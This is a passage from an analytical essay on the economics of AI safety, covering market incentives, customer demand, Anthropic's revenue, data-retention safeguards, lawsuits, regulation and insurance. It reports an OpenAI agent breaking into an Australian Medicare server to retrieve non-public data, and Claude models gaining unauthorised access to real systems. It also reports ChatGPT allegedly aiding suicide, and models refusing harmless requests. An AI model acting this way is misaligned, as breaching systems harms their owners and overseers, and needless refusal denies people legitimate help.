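2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumer demand sets the price.

Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy works backwards from the last one. A firm makes its model safer with training examples, which cost *λ* each. If the model has had the equivalent of *K* useful examples, accidents add *b*/*K*^*β* to the cost of each unit the firm sells, where *β* measures how quickly training reduces this added cost. *A* is how much profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one.

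One more example is worth *βbA*/*K*^(*β*+1) to the firm. It keeps adding them until this equals *λ*, which gives a target of

*K* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

The firm makes up the difference between this target and the useful training the provider has already done. If the provider has done more than the target, the firm adds nothing.

Suppose *β* and *λ* are both 1 and *bA* is 100, so the target is 10. If the provider's training is worth 4 to the firm, the firm adds 6. If the provider raises its share to 6, the firm cuts its own to 4, and the product is as safe as before. Up to that target, more effort by the provider saves its customers money without making their products safer.

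Competition raises the firms' safety target above the level that would maximise their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, which adds to its own profit but only moves business around within the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), *A* is 2.3 times as high as it would be if the industry acted together. With *β* at 1, the competing firms aim for about 53% more safety than they would if they acted together.

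This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, and it happens because the firms pay for their own accidents. But adding competitors can still reduce safety. With five such firms instead of two, each firm sells less, so it gains less from reducing its costs, and the target falls by about 17%.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it earns money from safety only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what a firm gains from a safer model. If it gets half, and the firms pay a flat subscription, it may do only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. This assumes that the firms still do some training themselves and that the usefulness of the provider's examples grows with the square root of their number. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has chosen how much to do.

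Charging by the token makes this worse. A token fee raises a firm's cost per unit, which puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals, so each dollar the provider collects costs the firm more than a dollar. With five firms in the same example, charging by the token lowers the provider's safety training from 25% of the industry's best level to about 18%. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token charges.

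The provider sometimes does enough safety training. When its training is good enough that the firms add none of their own, their rivalry creates strong demand for safety, which can make up for the provider's smaller share of the gain. Tsoy finds that if the firms still add some training, a moderate legal minimum for the provider increases the industry's total profit, because it achieves what the firms failed to arrange among themselves. A very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

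Tsoy's model is useful for understanding everyday errors but does not cover catastrophic risks. It has only one AI provider, so it cannot show whether Anthropic would gain or lose customers by being more careful than OpenAI. The firms buying the AI know how safe it is before they negotiate, so Akerlof's problem does not arise. The firms are also all alike, and none can use AI to drive the others out. Within those limits, the model gives a good reason to expect AI companies to invest in reliability even without commitments or laws.

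### Evidence from coffee

The extra cost of Fair Trade coffee, like that of AI safety, benefits people other than the buyer. In 2008 and 2009, Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether shoppers in 26 stores of a US grocery chain would pay that extra cost. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which it sold loose from bins.

The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose which store in each pair would get the Fair Trade label first. For four weeks, those stores had the label on their bins, while the others had a similar label with only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. The brand-only label controlled for the attention that any new label might attract.

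Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Sales of the closest unlabelled substitute fell by about 9%, so some of the gain probably came from buyers who switched from other coffees. In the two-company game, the careless company has a reason to change because customers leave it.

A second experiment added a dollar a pound to both prices, and a label explained that the money supported Fair Trade.

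| | French Roast | Coffee Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Price per pound | $11.99 to $12.99 | $10.99 to $11.99 |
| Price increase | 8% | 9% |
| Change in sales | up 2% | down about 30% |

Judging by earlier promotions, an 8% price increase would normally have reduced French Roast's sales by about a third. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%. Buyers of the cheaper coffee were about as sensitive to price as they had been without the label. Many of them seem to have switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99.

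Hainmueller and colleagues mention a 2006 survey in which more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more per pound for Fair Trade. But when the price of two Fair Trade coffees went up by a dollar, their combined sales fell by around 17%. Surveys about ethical products are therefore a poor guide to what people will buy.

The experiment suggests that some people will pay to protect strangers, and that many more will choose the ethical product if it costs the same. A careful AI company might therefore find it easier to win extra customers at the usual price than to charge more. The comparison is too favourable to AI safety in one way, because shoppers did not have to take the seller's word. An outside organisation inspects Fair Trade farms and licenses the label.

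### Do responsible companies make more money?

The evidence covering the most companies comes from decades of research on whether socially responsible companies are more profitable. *Does it pay to be good and does it matter* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) combined 251 studies and found an average correlation of 0.13 and a median of 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Weighting the studies gave a correlation of 0.11, which would account for only about 1% of the differences in financial performance between companies. The correlations were even smaller in the 106 studies from the most recent decade covered.

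Margolis and colleagues looked for conditions that changed the relationship, and revealed misdeeds stood out as an exception. That fits the reputation condition, since customers and investors can react only to what they find out.

An earlier review, *Corporate social and financial performance* by Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), was more optimistic. It drew on 33,878 observations and concluded that corporate virtue was "likely to pay off". The link between responsibility and financial performance was stronger when responsibility was measured by ratings of a company's reputation than by other measures. A good reputation may bring in money, but people may also think better of a company because it is successful. *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015), which analysed a sample of the same size, suggests that the published findings also varied with the journal's academic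 field.

Even a reliable correlation between responsibility and profit would not show that responsibility raises profits. Companies that act responsibly tend to be more profitable both before and after they do so, and a profitable company can more easily afford good working conditions, donations or safety research. A manager who is good at running a business may also be good at avoiding scandals, in which case responsibility and profit would go together without either causing the other.

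Anthropic's recent history can be read in the same two ways. The company moved staff into safety and security work after its revenue had already grown enormously. Its safety work may have helped attract customers, or revenue from customers may have funded that work.

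## Do customers choose AI companies for their safety?

In August 2025, Anthropic told investors that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, according to Kahn. By the end of September 2026, it had already earned $33.2 billion that year. Customers clearly want its products, but safety may not be the reason they buy them.

News reports on Anthropic's growth mix annual run rates with actual quarterly revenue, so the run rates must be divided by four for comparison. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts the run rate at $14 billion in February 2026, and Sureka, in *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*, gives $47 billion for May. Both are secondary sources. Anthropic told investors in October that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. The figure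 it filed in November was slightly higher, at $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Date | Figure | Type | Per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | Actual revenue | $1.4 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $10 billion | Run rate (forecast) | $2.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Run rate | $3.5 billion |
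| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | Actual revenue | $4.7 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | Run rate | $11.8 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | Actual revenue | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | Actual revenue | $17.0 billion |

A quarter of the May run rate is almost exactly what Anthropic earned in the second quarter.

OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic had caught up in the important business of selling API access, which lets other companies build AI models into their own products. According to Kahn, figures that the two companies gave investors that summer put API revenue at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

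OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their totals should be compared with care. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gives an example in which each company takes in $100 and owes a cloud partner $20 of it. OpenAI would report $80 and Anthropic $100. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, also found that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces in full in its S-1. A narrow lead for Anthropic could therefore disappear if both companies used the same accounting.

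### Market share

Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, publishes data on which AI companies its customers pay. In April 2026, more of them paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the number of customers does not show how much each one spends.

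In November 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make spending decisions at US companies. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, up from 12% in 2023. For coding, the share was 54%. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which reports these figures, notes that Menlo has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result. An earlier Menlo survey had given Anthropic about a third of the market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputed that survey's reliability and said it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000. The survey and the customer counts could both be right if Anthropic had fewer customers who each spent more.

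Anthropic depends on big spenders. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them more than $10 million. Anthropic's S-1 also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers now spend about nine times what the same customers spent a year earlier. PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140% to 170% in June.

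Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers using Anthropic far more. Anthropic's reputation for safety might explain why a customer signed up, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the customer went on to spend nine times as much.

### Consumers

Many Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, but few act on that worry by choosing a safety-focused company. In late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Claude had tens of millions, a figure Kahn took from news accounts. Anthropic said most Claude users used it for work.

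This doesn't prove that consumers are indifferent to safety, because ChatGPT is better known and consumers can hardly reward precautions they can't see. When Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, downloads of Claude surged.

Amodei gives a different reason for concentrating on businesses. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. A company that sells to businesses has less need to do so. This incentive is real, though Amodei's account of it favors his own business model over his rivals'. Selling to businesses may therefore have made some of Anthropic's commitments easier to keep.

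### What business buyers mean by safety

Amodei says that Anthropic found "synergies" between its safety research and what companies wanted to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn. A bank, for example, wants a model that follows instructions, invents fewer facts, keeps customers' data private, and that strangers can't manipulate into saying something embarrassing or illegal. These qualities protect the bank, whereas precautions against a catastrophe mostly protect outsiders.

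Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales brochure from the time of Claude 3.5, markets safety as a way to reduce the buyer's own risks. It lists the company's safety framework and research on models that hide their intentions, then describes the benefits to the buyer as fewer public relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines from regulators. The customers it quotes also talk about their own risks. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, used Claude in its contact centre because Claude could limit made-up answers, detect abusive language and resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

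An executive at one of those customers, the banking software company nCino, said that one of the first things his company asked AI providers about was their policy on trust and security. It thought Anthropic was ahead, and was then very impressed by how well the model performed. For a buyer like this, safety may be a condition that a company must meet before performance decides the sale. Rolfes similarly says Anthropic has to maintain trust so that people keep using its models. A company can lose sales by falling below such a standard without gaining many by going far above it.

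The brochure is weak evidence because a seller chooses which customers to quote. Salesforce offers somewhat better evidence. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from customers in finance and health care, where a leak is expensive. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' impression.

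Some safeguards protect both the customer and the public. Anthropic runs separate AI models, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what Claude answers. These help stop users from tricking Claude into explaining how to make a weapon, and the same resistance to tricks is useful to a company that doesn't want its chatbot to reveal secrets. A customer who pays to keep its secrets safe therefore also helps fund protection against weapons misuse. Amodei's claim about synergies is most convincing in cases like this.

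However, the reliability that customers want overlaps only partly with safety. Anthropic also removes papers on potentially dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, which has no obvious benefit for a bank. Revenue from customers who want reliability will fund a precaution like that only if Anthropic chooses to spend some of its profit on it.

### Coding, distribution and price

Kahn calls safety "a persuasive selling point" for businesses, but he also gives plenty of evidence that they choose AI companies for other reasons. The design software company Figma built many of its early AI features with OpenAI's models. It chose Claude for a new product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code, and it kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. A company looking for the safest supplier would have little reason to use different suppliers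 for different tasks.

Microsoft's decision is even stronger evidence because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and had a financial reason to keep using its models. Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant for office software, but switched to Claude after finding that it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

Coding accounts for a large part of Anthropic's revenue, though the estimates are rough. AI Tool Briefing reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, or 18% of the company's total. It also cites reports from that spring that put the share between 50% and 60%. Claude Code would have had to grow about tenfold by May for both figures to be right. Claude Code's share also understates how much Anthropic depends on coding, since programmers use Claude through other companies' tools too.

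Anthropic also had help with distribution. Amazon committed $8 billion to the company and built Claude into AWS, the world's largest cloud service, where many businesses already keep their data. The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant help sell Claude to their clients. Anthropic's focus on business customers, who PitchBook estimates provide 80% of its revenue, also set it apart from OpenAI.

Low prices can't explain Anthropic's success, because its rivals' models were considerably cheaper in late 2025. Kahn found that most businesses were willing to pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on important tasks, though he expected this to change if the gap between models narrowed. The premium that Anthropic's customers paid may therefore have been for accuracy, rather than for safety as in the economic models. An IBM executive told Kahn that one of the company's coding products wouldn't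 have been good enough without Claude, but would probably have been too expensive if built on Claude alone.

By June 2026, some buyers were paying closer attention to their AI spending. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some free models were just as good. Customers who were paying Anthropic for its safety would not consider a cheaper model just as good only because it could do the same work.

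Anthropic has since cancelled a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, one of its cheaper models, from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. However, AllMind notes that Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a customer can pay more even if the price per token stays the same.

Shoppers' responses to the Fair Trade label were easier to interpret because the coffee was the same with or without it. No two AI companies sell the same model, so sales alone don't show how much customers value Anthropic's safety and how much they value its models' ability to write code. A period in which a rival's models improved while Anthropic's reputation for safety stayed the same would help separate the two.

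### The third quarter of 2026

The summer of 2026 came fairly close to this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Cape Fear Advisors noted that, for the first time, the company had added less revenue than in the previous quarter, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that Claude had become less useful relative to its competitors. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions other people's claims that businesses use less AI in the summer, and the data-retention terms for Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely available model.

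Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. If Anthropic had kept the about $600 million it lost to lower prices and discounts, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. It would still have added less revenue than in the second quarter.

The slowdown suggests that customers did not choose Claude mainly for its safety, because if they had, a better model from OpenAI should not have mattered much. But safety concerns may also have contributed to the slowdown. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and some customers may have trusted the company less as a result.

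Customers did not leave in large numbers either. Growth of 47% in three months would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic's short-notice purchases of computing power also suggest strong demand, though some may have been for its own research. Some customers may have stayed because of its reputation while they waited for a better model. The revenue figures can't show how many did, but they show that safety was not enough to keep Anthropic growing at its earlier pace.

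### Safeguards that put customers off

Some safety measures make the product worse for honest customers. The most familiar example is when a model refuses a harmless request because it misclassifies it as dangerous. Customers notice these refusals immediately but don't see the attacks that the same safeguard prevents elsewhere.

Anthropic tried to reduce this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable passes risky-looking requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's estimate that this affects fewer than 5% of sessions. Sureka writes that Fable beats Opus 4.8 by more than 10% on important tests of software engineering and office work. A customer whose harmless request triggers the safeguard therefore gets a somewhat worse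 answer rather than no answer.

The average is under 5%, but the rate may be much higher for certain customers. A security firm that looks for weaknesses in its clients' software, or a laboratory that studies viruses, routinely asks questions that look risky. Forrester objects that only Anthropic can adjust how sensitive the safeguard is. Such firms and laboratories have the strongest reason to try a competitor with looser rules.

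Fable's data-retention rule caused a wider dispute. Many businesses had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic overrode these contracts for Fable and its restricted counterpart, Mythos, by requiring this data to be stored for at least 30 days, and longer if it was investigating a possible safety problem. Customers who objected could keep their old terms only by staying with older Claude models.

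Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the reason. A skilled attacker can split a cyberattack into many tasks and spread them across sessions and accounts, so each looks innocent. Software that checks each conversation separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Stolen passwords are hard to detect for the same reason. Anthropic also said it had never trained its models on business customers' data without permission and was not storing the data for that purpose.

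Many businesses decided not to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Even the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, declined to give Fable its verified test because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. A law firm or hospital may have a legal duty to control who can see its records, so it could have understood the purpose of the data retention rule and still been unable to accept it. These customers chose to protect their own data over a kind of safety that mainly protected other people.

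Anthropic had warned in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt something similar. OpenAI instead promised business customers zero retention with its most capable models.

At the start of September, after about three months, Anthropic gave way. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pressure from businesses and noted that it followed OpenAI's move. Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which works as follows:

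1. The customer can store its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems scan the stored data for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords.
3. If they find something, they send a warning to the customer, whose own staff review it. No Anthropic employee has to read the data.

On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep the data on their own servers. Anthropic developed the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and doesn't charge for it.

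The new system preserves much of the original purpose, and some customers may value it as protection against thieves. But until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without data retention, so Anthropic gave up the monitoring over time that it had called necessary for catching sophisticated misuse by those customers. The new warnings also go to the customer, which works well if an outsider has stolen an employee's password but less well if the customer is misusing the model. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which was planning a similar system, had explained how its software would read data that its staff couldn't see.

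This episode is better evidence of what customers will accept for the sake of safety than their own marketing claims. Anthropic asked them to give up some privacy, with no increase in price, for a safeguard that mostly benefited other people. Many declined, and a rival was ready to serve them. Anthropic then looked for a design that gave customers more of what they wanted and burdened them less. Careful engineering can reduce the burden of a safeguard in this way, but Anthropic had to weaken the safeguard while it worked on the new design.

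Enforcing usage restrictions also costs sales. Customers that Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken commercial rules unrelated to safety. Anthropic does not expect to lose all of this revenue, but it does expect that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. It also warned in the S-1 that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, as Nolan reported.

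Anthropic could absorb the loss of the full 7% of its revenue more easily than a company with flat sales could, because growth at the third quarter's rate would replace it in less than three weeks. If growth keeps slowing, each customer Anthropic turns away will be harder to replace.

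## What do AI companies pay for weaker safeguards?

Customers rarely pay extra for precautions that mainly protect outsiders, so a safety-focused company may have to rely on carelessness becoming expensive for its rivals. In the two-company game, the fast company would become careful if staying fast cost it enough, and others besides customers can impose that cost. People harmed by a product can sue for damages. Regulators can fine a company or ban a product. Insurers can charge more for weak safeguards or refuse coverage. Customers and investors who hear about a failure can take their money elsewhere.

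The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on its likelihood as well as its size. If skipping some tests saves $100 million and carries a 5% chance of a $1 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $50 million, so skipping them is still profitable on average. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because a company that expects to be ten times larger in three years can treat a fine due then as a minor expense.

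### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed, each in a court of their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT has assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

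The states are using consumer protection law, so much of their case is about what OpenAI promised. They describe a façade of safety that included an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Such suits may make companies keep their commitments, but they may also lead companies to commit to less, because a company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue in this way. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

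Private plaintiffs began suing earlier. Asianet Newsable reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a US teenager, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and wrongful death. Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after allegedly discussing his plans at length with ChatGPT. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven more California suits, including claims of assisted suicide and product liability. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind them, had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI before filing four more in October. The California courts are handling many of these together. Also in October, a mother proposed a class action over children's data.

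OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. These figures don't rebut the claims about the much smaller number of users who came to harm.

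The plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations, so nobody knows what the claims will cost. The closest comparison is Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In late 2025, Altman expected OpenAI to reach $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*. At that rate, a settlement as large as Meta's would have taken almost a year of revenue. But the eight states, most of them small, have less bargaining power than the coalition that pursued Meta, and OpenAI has grown since.

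Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so members of the president's party are trying to make companies pay for weak safeguards despite the White House's dislike of AI regulation.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server follow its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

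OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell Australia, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

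The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. The law could hurt OpenAI more than the embarrassment did, but it would presumably apply to other AI companies too. A company that already takes the required precautions would still benefit, because its rivals would have to start paying for them.

Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which suggests outsiders might never notice many such lapses. The eight states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If companies suffer mainly for the incidents they report, they have a reason to look less carefully for incidents or keep quiet about them. A legal duty to report would weaken that incentive, because companies would also be penalized for keeping quiet.

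### Grok and the regulators

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's Grok to turn photos of real people into sexualised images, which spread on Musk's social network, X. The victims included women, celebrities and politicians whose ordinary photos were online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Children were also victims, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of 2025, but internal documents reportedly showed that its safety team had two or three people for most of that year.

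Regulators should find this case easier than most, because the images of children are plainly illegal. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said at the time that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

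Nine months later, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok was still found to produce sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. But X had strengthened its age checks for pornography after Ofcom found gaps.

The European Commission had also not decided its investigation by the start of December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the act less. A government that rejects safety rules at home can therefore also weaken the penalties its companies face abroad.

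An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week. A ban can deter more than a fine because a company can't just pay and keep selling the product. But a ban depends on enforcement, and Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones.

### Anthropic by the same test

The largest known payment in any of these companies' cases is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle copyright claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, when it made the deal, but a year later the company brought in that much revenue in about eight days.

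Authors whose books were copied had advantages that victims of an AI accident usually lack. They could identify their own books among the copies, and US copyright law allows damages for each work without proof of a financial loss. Someone whose computer was attacked may never find out whether the attacker used Claude, ChatGPT or no AI at all. Courts can therefore make a company pay more for a moderate harm that is easy to trace than for a worse one that is not.

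Anthropic admits that its safeguards can fail. Nolan reports that the company's S-1 lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its models. Anthropic also says that its most capable models could help people seeking dangerous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

In July, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models. These cases resemble the Medicare breach, and their cost is just as hard to determine. Anthropic has also disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission. Tougher liability would help Anthropic against its rivals only if it had fewer or smaller accidents than they did.

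### What insurers can do

Insurance could in principle give companies a reason to be careful before an accident happens. An insurer that expects to pay for a company's failures can inspect its safeguards and charge less if they are good. But the insurer must be able to tell good safeguards from bad ones, which is difficult when it has few past accidents to learn from.

AI losses are also harder for insurers to spread. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in any one year, so the premiums from all of them cover the losses. But a flaw in one widely used AI model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry, and that insurers may lack the expertise to cover one. Its current policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage", according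 to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

An insurer that can't price a risk may exclude it. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure whether it is covered. Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A company whose policy has an exclusion bears its own AI losses. This gives the company more reason to be careful, but the people it harms can no longer count on an insurer to pay if the company runs out of money.

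Exclusions could also help a careful AI developer win business. A bank whose insurance excludes AI losses will want the developer to take on more of the risk. Sellers reports that Anthropic's S-1 discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Such promises cost less for a developer with fewer accidents. Sellers also reports rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders.

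### When the harm is larger than the company

Even an uncapped promise is limited by what the company can pay. If damages exceed its assets, it goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left with its other creditors. Under limited liability, shareholders lose the value of their shares but not their houses or savings.

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October 2026. For simplicity, suppose a company can pay at most $100 billion and can buy a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a particular accident by one percentage point. Suppose also that courts always find the company responsible and order it to pay for all the harm.

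| Harm from the accident | Yearly value of the precaution to everyone | Yearly saving for the company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Liability gives the company the right incentive for accidents that cause up to $100 billion in damage. For worse accidents, the precaution still saves the company only $1 billion a year, however great the damage. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, a company that cares only about money will not buy it, even to prevent a $10 trillion disaster.

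Liability can also steer safety spending towards the wrong accidents. Suppose the company could spend the same amount to lower the annual chance of a $50 billion accident by three percentage points. This would save it $1.5 billion a year on average, so it would choose this over the precaution against the $10 trillion disaster, even though that precaution is worth far more to everyone else. The company would also gain nothing by halving the damage from a $1 trillion accident, because $500 billion in damage would still bankrupt it.

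The limit is less strict than the table suggests if investors expect large future profits, because shareholders would lose those too. But a company close to bankruptcy has very little left to lose. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its victims might also have to compete with suppliers claiming money under its roughly $895 billion of spending commitments.

Compulsory insurance is a common answer when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, but it can't cover losses beyond what insurers can pay. Preventing the largest harms therefore has to depend on rules that apply before an accident, or on leaders who care about more than the company's money, rather than on the threat of paying afterwards.

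### Have the costs hurt anyone's business?

Ofcom's investigation did not stop xAI's parent company, SpaceX, from raising a then-record sum in June 2026. The sale is an imperfect test of whether weaker safeguards deter investors, since SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Certain index funds also had to buy the shares within ten trading days, whatever their holders thought of the company, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Anthropic's copyright settlement and July incidents likewise did not prevent its own record share sale in November.

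There is no clear sign that users have left OpenAI in large numbers. In their October complaints, the states put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half. OpenAI lost its lead among Ramp's business customers in April, but Claude's strength in coding is a more likely explanation than the lawsuits over ChatGPT's treatment of vulnerable people. The states sued later, and any effect of their suits on sales may take longer to appear.

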